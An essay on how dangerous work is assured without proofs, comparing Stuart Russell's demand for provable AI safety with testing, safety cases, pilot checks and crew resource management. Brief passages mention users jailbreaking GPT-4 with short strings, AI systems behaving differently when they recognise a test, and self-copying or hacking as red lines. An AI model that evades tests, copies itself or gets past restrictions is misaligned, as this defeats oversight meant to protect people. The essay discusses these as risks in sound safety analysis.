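# How pilots, nuclear operators and officials are assured without proofs, and whether AI should meet the same standard

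## The demand for proof and the objection that humans are never proved safe

Assurance is justified confidence that a person or system is acceptably safe for a given job, together with the evidence for that confidence. Much dangerous work depends on assurance about people. Passengers board aircraft flown by strangers, and people live beside reactors run by a few operators. Nobody can prove that a particular pilot will never make a fatal mistake. Regulators and employers instead use institutional controls, which are rules and practices that apply to whoever holds the role, such as a licence, a medical examination, a test every few months or a second person in the room.

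Some researchers say that assurance of this kind is not enough for artificial intelligence (AI), and that developers should prove powerful AI systems safe before releasing them. Others reply that no human has ever met that standard, so it is unfair to set it for a computer. Philosophers still argue about this reply, called the double-standard objection.

### Russell's demand

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of the standard textbook on AI, argues that the acceptable risk of human extinction from AI should be lower than the accepted risk of a nuclear meltdown. He told the journalist Damian Whitworth, in *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* (December 2025), that if people accept a one-in-ten-million chance of a meltdown per year, the limit for extinction should be between one in 100 million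 and one in a billion. Heads of AI companies have put the chance of a catastrophe much higher, with Dario Amodei of Anthropic saying 25 per cent and Sundar Pichai of Google 10 per cent. Russell concluded that AI systems are "100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow".

These figures are rough, and Russell has varied them. In *The men who made AI think it might kill us all*, Tanit Koch reports the same argument with a meltdown risk of one in a million. Russell told Handelsblatt (2026) that the acceptable risk of extinction would presumably be zero. Actual nuclear regulation is looser than either meltdown figure. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has long used a benchmark of one in 10,000 per reactor per year for core damage, though most core damage would release far less radiation than Chernobyl did. The multiple is also unreliable. Ten per cent divided by one in 100 million is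 ten million, and it falls to 100,000 only if the 10 per cent is spread over about a century. The executives' estimates are guesses that specify no period. If they are even roughly right, though, the risk from AI is far above all of Russell's thresholds.

In a talk of July 2024, *AI: What If We Succeed?*, Russell asked for "formal mathematical guarantees" and for systems that are safe by construction, so that developers who had done their job properly would not need to test them at all. He compared the present situation to an imaginary aviation industry that bred giant birds instead of building aeroplanes. The birds can carry passengers but sometimes eat them or drop them in the ocean. When the regulator asks for evidence that accidents will be rare, the breeders have none, because nobody designed the birds. The birds stand for large language models, which developers train on data and do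 not design part by part. Russell argued that companies chose a technology about which they cannot make confident statements, and that this is their problem and not the regulator's.

Russell's own alternative is what he calls an assistance game, which Michael Cheng describes in *Write-up of the Ethics in AI Colloquium*. A human and a machine share one payoff, the human's, but the machine does not know what it is. The machine therefore has reason to ask, to defer, and to let the human switch it off, and under certain assumptions one can prove that the human will be content with the result. In the 2024 talk, Russell conceded that nobody could yet offer such a system in place of ChatGPT.

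Russell also concedes that "safe" is hard to define for a general-purpose system. An aeroplane should not touch the ground unless someone wants it to, he told Handelsblatt, but there is no such short rule for a machine with countless uses. He therefore proposes behavioural red lines: an AI system must not copy itself without permission, break into other computers or advise terrorists on biological weapons, and its developer must show in advance that it will not. The acceptable risk may differ between red lines. According to Stellar Moments' webinar summary, *Stuart Russell on Why AI Safety Needs a Voice Beyond Big Tech* (2026), he thought that an AI posing as a human once a month might be tolerable, while the acceptable risk of extinction was something like one in 100 million a year.

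Russell uses the word "proof" in two senses. Sometimes he means a theorem. At other times he means what regulators already require, "as we do for medicines, and airplanes, and nuclear power plants", as he said in the 2024 talk. A drug company meets that requirement by running trials, and a regulator judges the statistics, with no theorem involved. Someone could think it excessive to demand theorems from AI developers and still want them to produce that kind of evidence.

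### The reply that humans are black boxes too

The objection is older than Russell's figures and was first made against a different demand, that people should be able to explain machines' decisions. In 2018 France's digital-economy minister, Mounir Mahjoubi, said that the government should not use any algorithm whose decisions it could not explain. The Economist called this an overreaction in a leader that year, *Humans may not always grasp why AIs act. Don't panic*. A black box is a system whose inputs and outputs people can observe but whose inner workings they do not understand, and the magazine argued that the most common black boxes are human beings. Brain scans do not reveal why a person made a decision. Even honest people have limited access to their own minds, so the reasons they give are often rationalisations.

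Vijay Pande, an investor at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, made the same case about medicine in an essay first published in The New York Times. He wrote that a doctor, when asked how she reached a diagnosis, will mention some of the data but cannot say which studies, teachers and earlier patients shaped her judgement, or how much of it was a hunch. Pande went further than The Economist and called AI more transparent than doctors, since engineers can audit a model and probe it in ways that nobody can probe a brain.

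In *Fear the Black Box*, a reply to Pande, Robin Berjon objected that a doctor's explanation has to lay out steps that a colleague could follow, repeat and correct, but need not list which neurons fired. A doctor who reaches a surprising conclusion can defend it to other doctors, whereas a surprising output from a learned model may be a brilliant insight or a bug. The Economist's remark about rationalisation weakens this argument, because a tidy explanation may not be the real cause of the decision. It does not affect Berjon's other argument, about safeguards. Medicine accepts some treatments whose mechanism nobody understands, but only after clinical trials. If brains and software are interchangeable as makers of decisions, he concluded, "they must be equally fungible in the safeguards that surround them".

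The two sides are closer than they look. The Economist said that society copes with human flaws through laws, rules and regulations, and that many of these would fit machines "with a little tinkering". That suggests a third possibility besides demanding proof and waiving it, in which institutions provide assurance, as they already do for humans. How much tinkering the controls would need depends on how each one works, how well it works, and which facts about human beings it implicitly relies on.

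### Proofs, safety cases and the software in airliners

In computing, proof means formal verification, a mathematical demonstration that a system satisfies a stated property for every possible input, not just the inputs someone tested. Engineers have applied it to flight controls, railway signalling, pacemakers and the cores of operating systems, according to *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems*, a 2013 survey by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The guarantee covers only the stated property, so it is only as good as the specifier's ability to foresee the hazards, as John Fox warned in a 1993 passage that MIRI quotes. Formal verification is also laborious. On one project that specialists often cited as a major success, engineers used formal techniques on about a tenth of the system.

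Most of the software in certified airliners has not been proved correct either. Airbus does use formal verification extensively, as Russell told Imane Bello in *Paris AI Safety Breakfast #1* (2024). In 2003, researchers used an analysis tool called Astrée to prove that the main flight-control program of the Airbus A340 contains no run-time errors such as division by zero. That proof is useful, but it does not show that the aircraft will fly safely. The usual standard for the most critical programs, DO-178C, sets 71 objectives (Littlewood and Strigini, *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, 2014), which cover such things as written requirements, reviews and tests. Developers may use formal proofs to meet some of these objectives but do not have to.

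Other industries ask for a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) traces the method to the British nuclear industry in 1965, in response to the Windscale reactor fire of 1957. The regulator sets a goal, and the operator, who knows the plant better, has to argue that the plant meets it. The offshore oil industry adopted the method after the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988. A safety case can include theorems, test results, maintenance records and other evidence, so it is much more flexible than a proof and easier to do badly. After a Royal Air Force Nimrod was lost over Afghanistan in 2006, a review showed how a safety case could become a paperwork exercise. Habli and colleagues, who favour safety cases, acknowledge that critics find little robust evidence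 that they work as a form of regulation, and that industries adopt them largely because they look sensible.

### How much testing can show

Where proofs are scarce, testing might take their place, but how much testing can show depends on the target failure rate, the highest frequency of a given accident that a regulator accepts. For the worst failures of airliner systems, the target is about one per billion flying hours.

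Suppose a system fails with probability *p* on each trial and the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no failure in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 per cent and taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. After *n* trials without a failure, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 3/*n*. If the true rate were higher, the tests would produce at least one failure more than 95 times in 100. The same rule holds for hours of running if failures occur at a constant rate.

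| Failure-free hours | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Time for one system running non-stop |
|---|---|---|
| 40,000 | 1 in 13,000 hours | 4.6 years |
| 30 million | 1 in 10 million hours | 3,400 years |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion hours | 340,000 years |

The top row is for a pilot. US rules limit an airline pilot to 1,000 flying hours in any 365 days, so forty years at the limit come to 40,000 hours. An accident-free career of that length supports only the claim that the pilot's accident rate is below one in about 13,000 hours. It would take 750 such careers to reach 30 million hours, so no pilot's own record can show that she meets the kind of target that regulators set for the aircraft. The combined record of all pilots is more informative, because airlines fly tens of millions of hours a year. Human pilots also change slowly, so old records are still evidence about new pilots,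 whereas a new version of a program may behave quite differently from the last one.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Ricky Butler and George Finelli showed that confirming that software meets the most demanding reliability targets would take an impossible amount of testing, and that extrapolating from the falling number of bugs during development does not solve the problem. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, published the same year, Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini concluded that someone who knows only that a program has run for a thousand hours without failure should give it only about an even chance of surviving the next thousand.

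Even the 3/*n* bound assumes that each test case turns up with the same probability as in real operation, as *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) explains. Engineers call this pattern of use the operational profile. Nobody knows the operational profile of a general-purpose AI model in advance, and some of its users will search for inputs that break it. In his conversation with Bello, Russell gave the example of GPT-4. OpenAI tested it at length before release, but users then got past its restrictions with short strings of characters. He added that a system able to recognise a test could behave differently during it.

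Software is also harder to test than a bridge. A bridge responds smoothly to load, so measurements at a few critical points predict the rest, an analogy that *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) takes from the computer scientist John Rushby. A program can contain a branch that almost no input ever reaches, and its behavior there may be unrelated to its behavior elsewhere. The same paper holds that newer statistical methods don't require smoothness, so the lack of it makes testing harder but may not rule it out.

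Testing works well for modest reliability targets and small programs. Some safety systems, such as the equipment that shuts down a reactor, act only on demand, so their reliability is measured by the chance of failure per demand. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) mentions a requirement of 10,000 to 100,000 test demands under classical statistics. If every test succeeded, the 3/*n* rule would support a claimed failure probability of about one in 3,300 to one in 33,000, depending on the number of tests. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014) describes a program small enough to test completely. It takes three 8-bit numbers and three yes-or-no flags, which gives about 134 million possible inputs, and a 32-core computer could try them all within a day. A language model accepts whole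 documents, so it has far too many possible inputs to test them all.

How, then, does anyone justify a claim of one failure per billion hours? Littlewood and Strigini answer that careful development supports it indirectly, by giving reason to think that the software may have no faults at all. Let *q* be the probability that it has none, and *f* the probability that it fails on any one flight if it does have some. The chance of surviving *n* flights is then

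*q* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *f*)ⁿ.

The second term shrinks as the flights add up, but the first stays the same. If assessors are 90 per cent sure that the program is free of faults, its chance of surviving any number of flights is at least 90 per cent. Failure-free flights then raise confidence further, since they are evidence against a serious fault. However, *q* depends on expert judgement about how well people did their work, which is a weakness. In this respect, assuring aircraft software is already more like assuring people than proving a theorem.

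### Safeguards that fail together

Another way to reach a very low failure rate is to use several safeguards and multiply their failure rates together. If two emergency pumps each fail to start once in a thousand attempts, and the failures are independent, both will fail together once in a million. But suppose both pumps are in the same basement, which is flooded one in every 10,000 times the plant needs them. Both pumps then fail at least once in 10,000 attempts, a hundred times the calculated rate. This is called a common-cause failure, in which one event disables several safeguards at once.

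Programs written by different people can also fail together. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson gave the same specification to 27 programmers working separately and ran the resulting programs on a million test cases. The programs failed on the same cases far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Butler and Finelli used such findings to argue that running several versions side by side does not solve the testing problem, because the calculation assumes that the versions fail independently, which nobody can demonstrate.

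The same arithmetic applies to people. If two pilots each miss a warning one time in a hundred, both will miss it one time in 10,000 only if their lapses are independent. Two pilots on the same night schedule are tired at the same hour, so their lapses are not independent.

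## Airline pilots: licences and recurring simulator checks

A pilot's own record is too short to show how reliable she is, so aviation authorities test pilots before they may carry passengers and throughout their careers. They mainly use recurrent checks, which pilots must pass at fixed intervals to keep working. Most of these checks take place in a full flight simulator, a moving replica of one aircraft type's cockpit with a computer-generated view through the windows.

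### Getting a licence and joining an airline

A trainee generally spends about 18 months on light aircraft and theory examinations before joining an airline, according to *Keeping fresh*, an article by the flight-tracking company Flightradar24. Under EU rules (EUR-Lex, 2026), she can sit the examinations only if her flying school recommends her, and she needs at least 75 per cent in every paper. She has four attempts at each paper, six sittings in total and about 18 months from her first attempt to pass them all. If she exceeds any of these limits, she has to retake the whole set, including the papers she passed.

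Next she takes a skill test, flying with an examiner, who may also question her. To fly an airliner she then needs a type rating, a qualification for one aircraft type such as the Airbus A320. Each type rating has its own course and skill test.

Airlines in many countries hire first officers, the second pilots in the cockpit, with a few hundred flying hours, but the United States requires far more. US federal regulations, published online as the eCFR, require even a first officer to hold an airline transport pilot certificate. That normally takes 1,500 flying hours, though military pilots and graduates of some university courses need fewer. A captain needs another 1,000 hours in airline or comparable operations.

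A newly hired US pilot first watches at least two flights from the observer's seat. For her first 25 hours in a jet, she works under a check pilot, an experienced pilot with authority to test others. An inspector from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) also watches each new captain on at least one flight. The new pilot must then complete 100 hours in that type of aircraft within 120 days to consolidate her skills.

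Some rules limit what a newly qualified pilot may do even after she has passed every test. Until a first officer has 100 hours on an aircraft type, the captain normally has to make the takeoffs and landings in poor visibility, on slippery runways or in crosswinds above 15 knots. One of the two pilots must also have at least 75 hours on the type, so airlines may not pair two newcomers.

### How often pilots are checked

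Pilots in normal passenger service, which airlines call "the line", face two kinds of checks. Simulator checks cover emergencies. In a line check, a check pilot watches the pilot on an ordinary flight.

| | US captain | US first officer | UK and European pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator | A check every 12 months, and a check or approved simulator course every 6 | A check or scenario-based course every 24 months, and a check or approved simulator course every 12 | A check every 6 months |
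| Line check | Every 12 months | Not required | Usually every 12 months |
| Recent flying | 3 takeoffs and landings in 90 days | 3 takeoffs and landings in 90 days | 3 takeoffs and landings in 90 days |

Airlines with approved alternative programmes may follow schedules other than these standard ones. Britain kept the European system when it left the EU, and the UK Civil Aviation Authority's rule *ORO.FC.230 Recurrent training and checking* includes the six-month interval. Under the authority's guidance, *AMC1 ORO.FC.230 Recurrent training and checking*, simulator training should cover every major system failure over three years.

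According to eCFR's *Pilot qualification*, a US pilot who misses the 90-day limit must make three more landings under a check pilot's supervision. She must also perform a takeoff with a simulated engine failure, and one of the landings must be an instrument landing in the worst visibility her airline may accept.

Research on amateur pilots supports the idea that flying skills fade without practice. *Private Pilot Flight Skill Retention 8, 16, and 24 Months Following Certification* (Childs, Spears and Prophet, 1983) followed 42 newly licensed private pilots, of whom 21 remained at the end. An examiner repeated the original flight test every eight months. Performance fell on almost every task, and the pilots were poor at predicting which of their skills had faded. Their scores on a written exam were unrelated to their errors in the air. These pilots flew rarely, and most had not flown for months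 before the last test, so the results are weak evidence of how fast airline pilots lose skill. They do suggest that neither a written exam nor a pilot's own opinion can replace a flight test.

### Inside a simulator session

*Pilot Training and Checking* (2016), non-binding guidance from the FAA, describes the manoeuvres and how precisely a pilot should fly them. An examiner can vary the weather and the order, but the content of a traditional check is largely predictable.

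The crew inspects the cockpit, starts the engines and taxis out. On one takeoff, the examiner triggers a problem such as a bird strike, burst tyre or cargo-door warning before the aircraft reaches V1, the speed after which it may be too late to stop on the runway. The pilot must close the throttles and brake as hard as possible.

On another takeoff, an engine fails just after V1, and the pilot must continue. The working engine pushes the nose towards the failed one, so she uses the rudder to keep the aircraft straight. She then lifts off, climbs away and decides whether to return or land elsewhere. The guidance allows her to stray up to 5 degrees from the required heading and 5 knots from the target speed.

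At altitude she may fly steep turns, banking at 45 degrees through at least half a circle. She should stay within 100 feet of her altitude and 10 knots of her speed, and roll out within 10 degrees of the chosen heading. She also shows she can prevent a stall, in which the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift. She has to recover at the first warning, usually a shaking control column, with the aircraft set up for takeoff, for cruising and for landing.

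The pilot then flies several approaches, some on one engine. On final approach, the needles that show her position relative to the correct path should stay within a quarter of their full range. If she reaches the minimum altitude without seeing the runway, she must climb away rather than go lower to look for it. The successful outcome of a manoeuvre must also never be in doubt, a general standard that can't be reduced to a list of tolerances.

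A pilot who fails an item can still pass the check. The examiner may tell her the check is suspended, teach her the manoeuvre, then resume the check and retest her. The airline must record the first failure, the extra training and the result of the second attempt. If she still cannot reach the standard, she may not fly passengers until she has passed a complete check. Examiners may also excuse a strong pilot from certain manoeuvres, but the FAA advises them not to excuse one who only just meets the standard.

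Second chances are sensible if the aim is to send competent pilots back to work, but they make pass rates hard to interpret. A pilot who flew every manoeuvre well and one who needed coaching on a manoeuvre both count as passes, and only the detailed record shows the difference.

### What a passed check can show

If a pilot has two simulator sessions a year for 30 years and handles an engine failure correctly in all 60, the 3/*n* rule gives 95 per cent confidence only that she would mishandle fewer than one in 20. But real engine failures at the critical moment of takeoff are rare. If one happened in every million takeoffs and she mishandled one in 20 of them, a mishandled failure would occur once in 20 million takeoffs. Checks can therefore be useful without showing that pilots are extremely reliable, because most of the safety here comes from the reliability of the engines.

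The calculation assumes that a pilot does as well in a real emergency as in a rehearsed one. NASA psychologist Stephen Casner and colleagues tested that assumption in *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events* (2013). They put 18 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator and gave them stalls, wind shear (a sudden change in the wind, dangerous near the ground) and engine failures on takeoff. The pilots responded correctly and in much the same way when the events were presented as in training, but their responses were less appropriate and varied widely when the same events came unexpectedly. Passing a familiar test was therefore weak evidence of how a pilot would handle an unexpected event.

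A second experiment, reported in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), tested the skills that autopilots have taken over. Casner and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly the same type of simulator with varying amounts of automation. Most could still read the instruments and control the aircraft by hand, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, working out the next navigational step and recognising a failed instrument. A check of how precisely someone holds a heading could easily miss these problems.

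Both samples were small. All the pilots also knew they were in a simulator, so even the "unexpected" events cannot have been as surprising as real ones, which probably makes the first result an understatement.

### From fixed manoeuvres to scenarios

Airlines and regulators were already moving away from the fixed list. In 1990 the FAA introduced the Advanced Qualification Program, a voluntary alternative to the standard US rules. An airline that joins analyses what its pilots have to do, writes its own training programme, and collects performance data to show the FAA that the programme works.

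Pilots in the American programme still fly a set of critical manoeuvres, and they also take a line operational evaluation, which simulates all or part of a flight with a full crew. Flightradar24 gives the example of a winter departure from New York for London in which a hydraulic system fails at the top of the climb. The crew loses some flight controls, and the aircraft will burn more fuel and need a longer runway. The pilots have to choose where to land, and several choices may be safe. The examiner judges how the two pilots share work, communicate and make decisions. If the outcome is unacceptable, both are likely to fail.

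Europe's equivalent is evidence-based training. Its designers choose topics from a large study of operational data, so that pilots practise handling problems that have recently occurred in service as well as those listed in the old rules. Examiners grade nine competencies, including manual flying, communication, workload management and decision-making. A 2020 EU regulation allowed airlines to replace all the traditional recurrent checks with this training. The British version, the UK CAA's *ORO.FC.231 Evidence-based training*, requires an airline to show first that its programme provides an equivalent level of safety.

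The argument for scenarios is that nobody can rehearse every emergency, so pilots need general abilities that work in situations they have never practised. Casner's first experiment supports at least the premise. But scoring scenarios is more subjective. Examiners can agree more easily on whether a pilot was 150 feet too low than on whether her leadership was adequate, so airlines have to train them to apply the same standards.

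It is less clear that scenarios are better at finding weak pilots. In a nationwide US survey, *Airline Pilots' Experiences in and Reactions to Their Check Rides*, pilots rated manoeuvre checks and scenario-based line operational evaluations. The hypothesis was that pilots would find the scenarios more useful because they resemble real flights, but they rated both favourably, with no meaningful difference. These ratings show what pilots think of their checks, but they are not direct evidence about accidents.

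### Hours, scores and examiners

The best comparison of inexperienced and experienced airline pilots in these checks comes from Australia. *Pilot experience and performance in an airline environment* (Todd and Thomas, 2013) used scores from three airlines to compare cadets, whom an airline trains from the beginning, with pilots who had built up their flying hours elsewhere. At the first airline, cadets had joined with an average of 246 hours and the others with 3,826.

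Every pilot in the study eventually passed, but cadets and other entrants differed in how often they exceeded the standard by scoring 4 or 5 out of 5. At the first airline, which supplied 473 simulator records, a smaller share of cadets than of other entrants exceeded the standard on seven of 17 measures. For an engine failure in cruise, for instance, 74 per cent of cadets did so, compared with 88 per cent of the others. At the second airline, which supplied simulator scores from five years after the pilots joined, the gap between the two groups had almost disappeared.

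Todd and Thomas concluded that there was no evidence that cadets were less competent, but their figures give some reason for caution. At the second airline, four of the 19 pilots with under 1,500 total hours had to repeat a landing with an engine out, compared with five of the 150 with more. Nineteen pilots is a small group, but a study that recorded only whether pilots eventually passed would not have shown this difference.

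Another weakness of the scores, acknowledged in the study, is that examiners may expect junior pilots to fly less well and so mark them lower, giving a 3 for flying that would earn a veteran a 4. At the second airline, marks for low-hour pilots seemed to go no higher than 3. Although the examiners did not know what the researchers were testing, they knew whom they were examining. The gaps might therefore reflect skill, the examiners' expectations or both.

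### Pilots who got through

Accident investigations sometimes reveal that a pilot's weaknesses were visible in old records. On 12 February 2009, Colgan Air flight 3407 crashed on approach to Buffalo, New York, killing all 49 people on board and one on the ground. The aircraft had become too slow, and the control column shook to warn of a stall. The captain should have lowered the nose, but he pulled it up and the aircraft stalled.

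The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the pilot had failed three flight tests before Colgan hired him and had disclosed only one. He failed further checks at Colgan, retrained and passed. The checks had detected problems several times, but each problem was treated as solved once he passed, and nobody considered the failures together. His training had covered the approach to a stall but not a full stall, so passing showed little about what he would do once the wing had lost lift.

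Congress responded in 2010 with a law that led to the 1,500-hour requirement for first officers. It was an odd remedy for this accident, because both Colgan pilots already exceeded it, the captain with about 3,400 hours and the first officer with about 2,200. The crew of Air France flight 447, which stalled and crashed into the Atlantic later in 2009, also had plenty of hours, as Todd and Thomas point out. More experience may well make pilots safer in general.

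Other changes addressed the failure better. A 2013 FAA rule required airlines to track pilots with repeated difficulties and give them remedial training. It also introduced simulator practice in recovering from full stalls, and airlines may not substitute a proficiency check for this practice. The FAA's *Pilot Professional Development* (2020) added leadership and mentoring training for captains. The 2010 law had also required the FAA to create a database where airlines could see an applicant's earlier failures.

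That database was still unfinished on 23 February 2019, when Atlas Air flight 3591, a Boeing 767 freighter, dived into Trinity Bay in Texas, killing all three people on board. Someone in the cockpit had accidentally switched on go-around mode, which adds power to climb away from a landing. The first officer, who was flying, probably mistook the acceleration for the nose pitching up, and pushed the nose down hard. This illusion is well known, but the FAA warns that it is difficult to reproduce in a simulator, so even a good check might not test for it.

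Investigators found that the first officer had a long history of reacting impulsively to surprises in training at several employers. He had concealed part of that history when he applied to Atlas, and the company's review of his records missed it. He had also failed his first flight test for the 767 rating, then retrained and passed. The Safety Board criticised the industry's methods of selecting and measuring pilots, and named the FAA's delay in setting up the pilot records database as a contributing factor. The FAA issued the final rule for the database in 2021, eleven years after Congress asked for it.

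Pakistan had a more basic failure in how it licensed pilots. After a Pakistan International Airlines Airbus crashed in Karachi in May 2020, killing 97 of the 99 people on board, the aviation minister told parliament that 262 of the country's 860 active pilots had dubious licences. He alleged that many had paid other people to sit their written examinations. The authorities later cleared most of the 262, but cancelled about 50 licences and suspended others. The EU banned the airline from July 2020 until November 2024, and Pakistan brought in the British regulator to run its pilot examinations.

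Reaching the 75 per cent pass mark is not evidence of a pilot's knowledge if somebody else wrote the answers. Foreign regulators had accepted Pakistani licences because they trusted the authority that issued them, so one corrupt examination system put many pilots' licences in doubt at once, a common-cause failure. Simulator checks at the airline provided some protection, because a stand-in cannot easily fly a check for a pilot the examiner knows.

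### What the accident rate owes to checks

Airline flying is very safe. The International Air Transport Association, the airlines' trade body, counted seven fatal accidents in 40.6 million flights in 2024, or about one in 5.8 million. More people died in 2025. A collision over Washington killed 67 people in January, and an Air India Boeing 787 crashed at Ahmedabad in June, killing 241 of the 242 on board and others on the ground. Fatal accidents are still so rare that one or two can change a year's rate considerably.

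Checks deserve some of the credit, but the accident rate cannot show how much. Engines have become far more reliable, and aircraft now warn crews about high ground and other traffic. Airlines train pilots to catch each other's mistakes, observe normal flights and screen recorded flight data for unstable approaches and hard landings. Doctors examine pilots regularly. All of these developed alongside modern simulator checks, so their effects are hard to separate from those of the checks.

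Comparisons between types of flying suggest that crash rates depend heavily on factors other than the pilot. A study that Todd and Thomas review found that commuter and air-taxi pilots with under 5,000 hours were almost twice as likely to crash as more experienced colleagues. But the fatal crash rate across that sector was 10 to 45 times the rate at major airlines. Major airlines may attract better pilots and check them more thoroughly, but they also have better aircraft, better-equipped airports and more support on the ground.

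The evidence that recurring checks prevent accidents is indirect. Skills fade without practice, examiners do find pilots who need more training, and investigators have traced fatal errors to weaknesses that earlier checks had recorded. A direct test would be to stop checking a random half of an airline's pilots and compare the two groups' accident rates, but no regulator would allow it. Fatal accidents are also so rare, at one in several million flights, that even a large airline might need decades to get a result.

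## Crew resource management: training crews to catch each other's errors

Recurrent checks mostly measure whether a pilot can fly. In two accidents of the late 1970s, the crews could fly well and someone in each cockpit had information that could have saved the aircraft, but the captain did not act on it. Airlines responded with crew resource management (CRM), which trains crews to share information, challenge one another and catch errors.

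### Tenerife and Portland

On 27 March 1977, fog covered the airport at Tenerife in the Canary Islands. A KLM Boeing 747 was at the end of the runway, ready to take off, while a Pan Am 747 was still taxiing along the same runway. The KLM captain was the airline's chief 747 instructor and had examined his first officer on the 747 about two months earlier. When the first officer pointed out that they had no clearance, the captain told him to ask for it. The controller then gave them a route to follow after takeoff, but not permission to take off. The captain released the brakes while the first officer was still reading the route back.

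The first officer did not object again. He ended his read-back by telling the controller that they were "now at takeoff", which the controller apparently took to mean that the aircraft was in position and waiting. The controller told KLM to stand by just as Pan Am radioed that it was still on the runway, and the overlap made both messages hard for the KLM crew to hear. But the flight engineer did hear Pan Am's next message, a promise to report when it was clear of the runway, and he asked twice whether Pan Am was not clear. According to the transcript in the FAA's *Boeing 747-206B and Boeing 747-121*, the captain answered "Oh, yes", and nobody questioned him further. The aircraft collided about 13 seconds later, killing 583 people in what is still the deadliest accident in aviation history.

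The Spanish Secretary of Civil Aviation's *Secretary of Aviation Report On Tenerife Crash* (1978) lists the captain's reply to the flight engineer as part of the fundamental cause. Investigators thought his prestige may have made it hard for the other two crew members to imagine him making such a mistake. He was also short of time, because new Dutch rules exposed captains to prosecution for exceeding their duty hours.

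On 28 December 1978, the crew of United Airlines flight 173, a DC-8 with 189 people on board, heard a loud thump as they lowered the landing gear near Portland, Oregon. A corroded part had broken, and the cockpit lights did not confirm that the gear was locked. The crew circled for about an hour while they worked on the problem and the flight attendants prepared the passengers for an emergency landing. Then the aircraft ran out of fuel and crashed about six miles from the airport, killing ten people.

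At about 17:49 the first officer asked what the fuel gauges showed, and the captain told him 5,000 pounds. They had used about 8,300 pounds in 37 minutes of circling, or 225 pounds a minute. Anyone in the cockpit could have calculated that the rest would last 22 minutes at that rate, until 18:11. When the captain asked for landing figures based on another 15 minutes in the air, the flight engineer warned him that this would "really run us low on fuel here". The captain kept circling, and later sent the flight engineer to check on the cabin. Neither colleague told him outright to land until the first engine had failed, a few minutes before 18:11. The aircraft crashed at about 18:15.

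The captain had 27,638 flying hours and had passed his latest proficiency check less than four months before the accident. In *United Airlines, Inc., McDonnell-Douglas, DC-8-61, Portland, Oregon* (1979), the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) blamed him for not monitoring the fuel. It added that the first officer and flight engineer had either failed to grasp the danger or failed to make it clear to him. It described the two of them as a source of "redundancy", the engineers' term for a spare that takes over when the main part fails.

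A first officer is a useful backup only if he notices the captain's error, says so clearly, and is believed. Suppose he notices 90 per cent of the captain's errors, speaks up half the time, and then persuades the captain 80 per cent of the time. He stops 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 36 per cent, of the errors. If he spoke up nine times in ten, the figure would rise to 65 per cent, without anyone getting better at spotting errors or flying. These numbers are invented, but they show why the NTSB recommended assertiveness training for junior crew members and "participative management" for captains.

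### What the courses teach

Flight Safety Australia's *Red Alert* (2006) describes NASA research that found failures of decision-making and leadership, among other things, in more than 60 US jet accidents between 1968 and 1976. NASA presented its findings to the airlines at a workshop in 1979, where the training got its original name, *cockpit* resource management. United Airlines started the first comprehensive American programme in 1981.

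The early courses borrowed from business seminars, as Helmreich, Merritt and Wilhelm recount in *The Evolution of Crew Resource Management Training in Commercial Aviation* (1999). Pilots diagnosed their management styles and played games such as choosing survival supplies for an imagined group lost on the Moon. Some pilots dismissed the courses as "charm school". Later courses dealt with flying, and today's teach habits that a crew can practise in the simulator.

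Crews learn to cross-check each other's actions. If one pilot types a new waypoint into the flight computer, the other confirms it before the aircraft turns towards it. They also learn closed-loop communication, in which the listener repeats a message and the speaker confirms the repetition. At Tenerife the controller answered "okay" to an ambiguous phrase, so the controller and the crew went on believing different things. Crews also learn to divide the work explicitly, so that one pilot flies while the other deals with the fault. On United 173, nobody seems to have been assigned to watch the fuel.

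Courses also teach junior pilots how to raise a concern, often as a statement in five parts. The pilot gets the captain's attention, expresses concern, states the problem, proposes a solution and asks for agreement. If the first officer of United 173 had learned this, he might have begun by addressing the captain by name and saying he was worried about the fuel. He would then have said that they had 5,000 pounds left, enough for about 22 minutes, proposed turning towards the airport at once and landing with whatever preparation the cabin had managed, and asked whether the captain agreed. Instead, he asked how much fuel there was, a question that a captain absorbed in another problem can answer correctly without noticing the danger.

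If the captain dismisses the concern, the first officer repeats it more bluntly. Many airlines also have a rule that when the pilot at the controls does not respond to two challenges, the other pilot assumes he is incapacitated and takes over. With this rule, the first officer does not have to decide in a few seconds whether a senior colleague is really unfit to fly.

By the late 1990s, Helmreich and colleagues feared that pilots had forgotten what the training was for. When asked what CRM was, crews tended to say that it helped them work together better, without mentioning errors. The researchers proposed teaching it as error management, on the assumption that everyone makes mistakes. A good briefing helps a crew avoid an error, and cross-checking catches one before it takes effect. If both fail, monitoring the aircraft's position may reveal the error in time to limit the damage. A later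 version, threat and error management, adds hazards that crews do not create, such as storms, high ground and confusing instructions from controllers. Crews try to anticipate these hazards before they lead to mistakes.

### Errors on ordinary flights

Simulator sessions cannot show whether pilots use CRM when nobody is grading them. In a line operations safety audit, a trained observer sits in the cockpit on normal flights and records hazards, errors and the crew's responses. The airline promises not to punish anyone for what the observer sees.

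Ashleigh Merritt and James Klinect summarised more than 4,500 such flights in 2006. Crews made at least one error on about 80 per cent of them. Around a quarter of the errors led to another error or put the aircraft in a state it should not have been in, such as too high or too fast on approach. Crews did not notice or did not respond to about 45 per cent of the errors.

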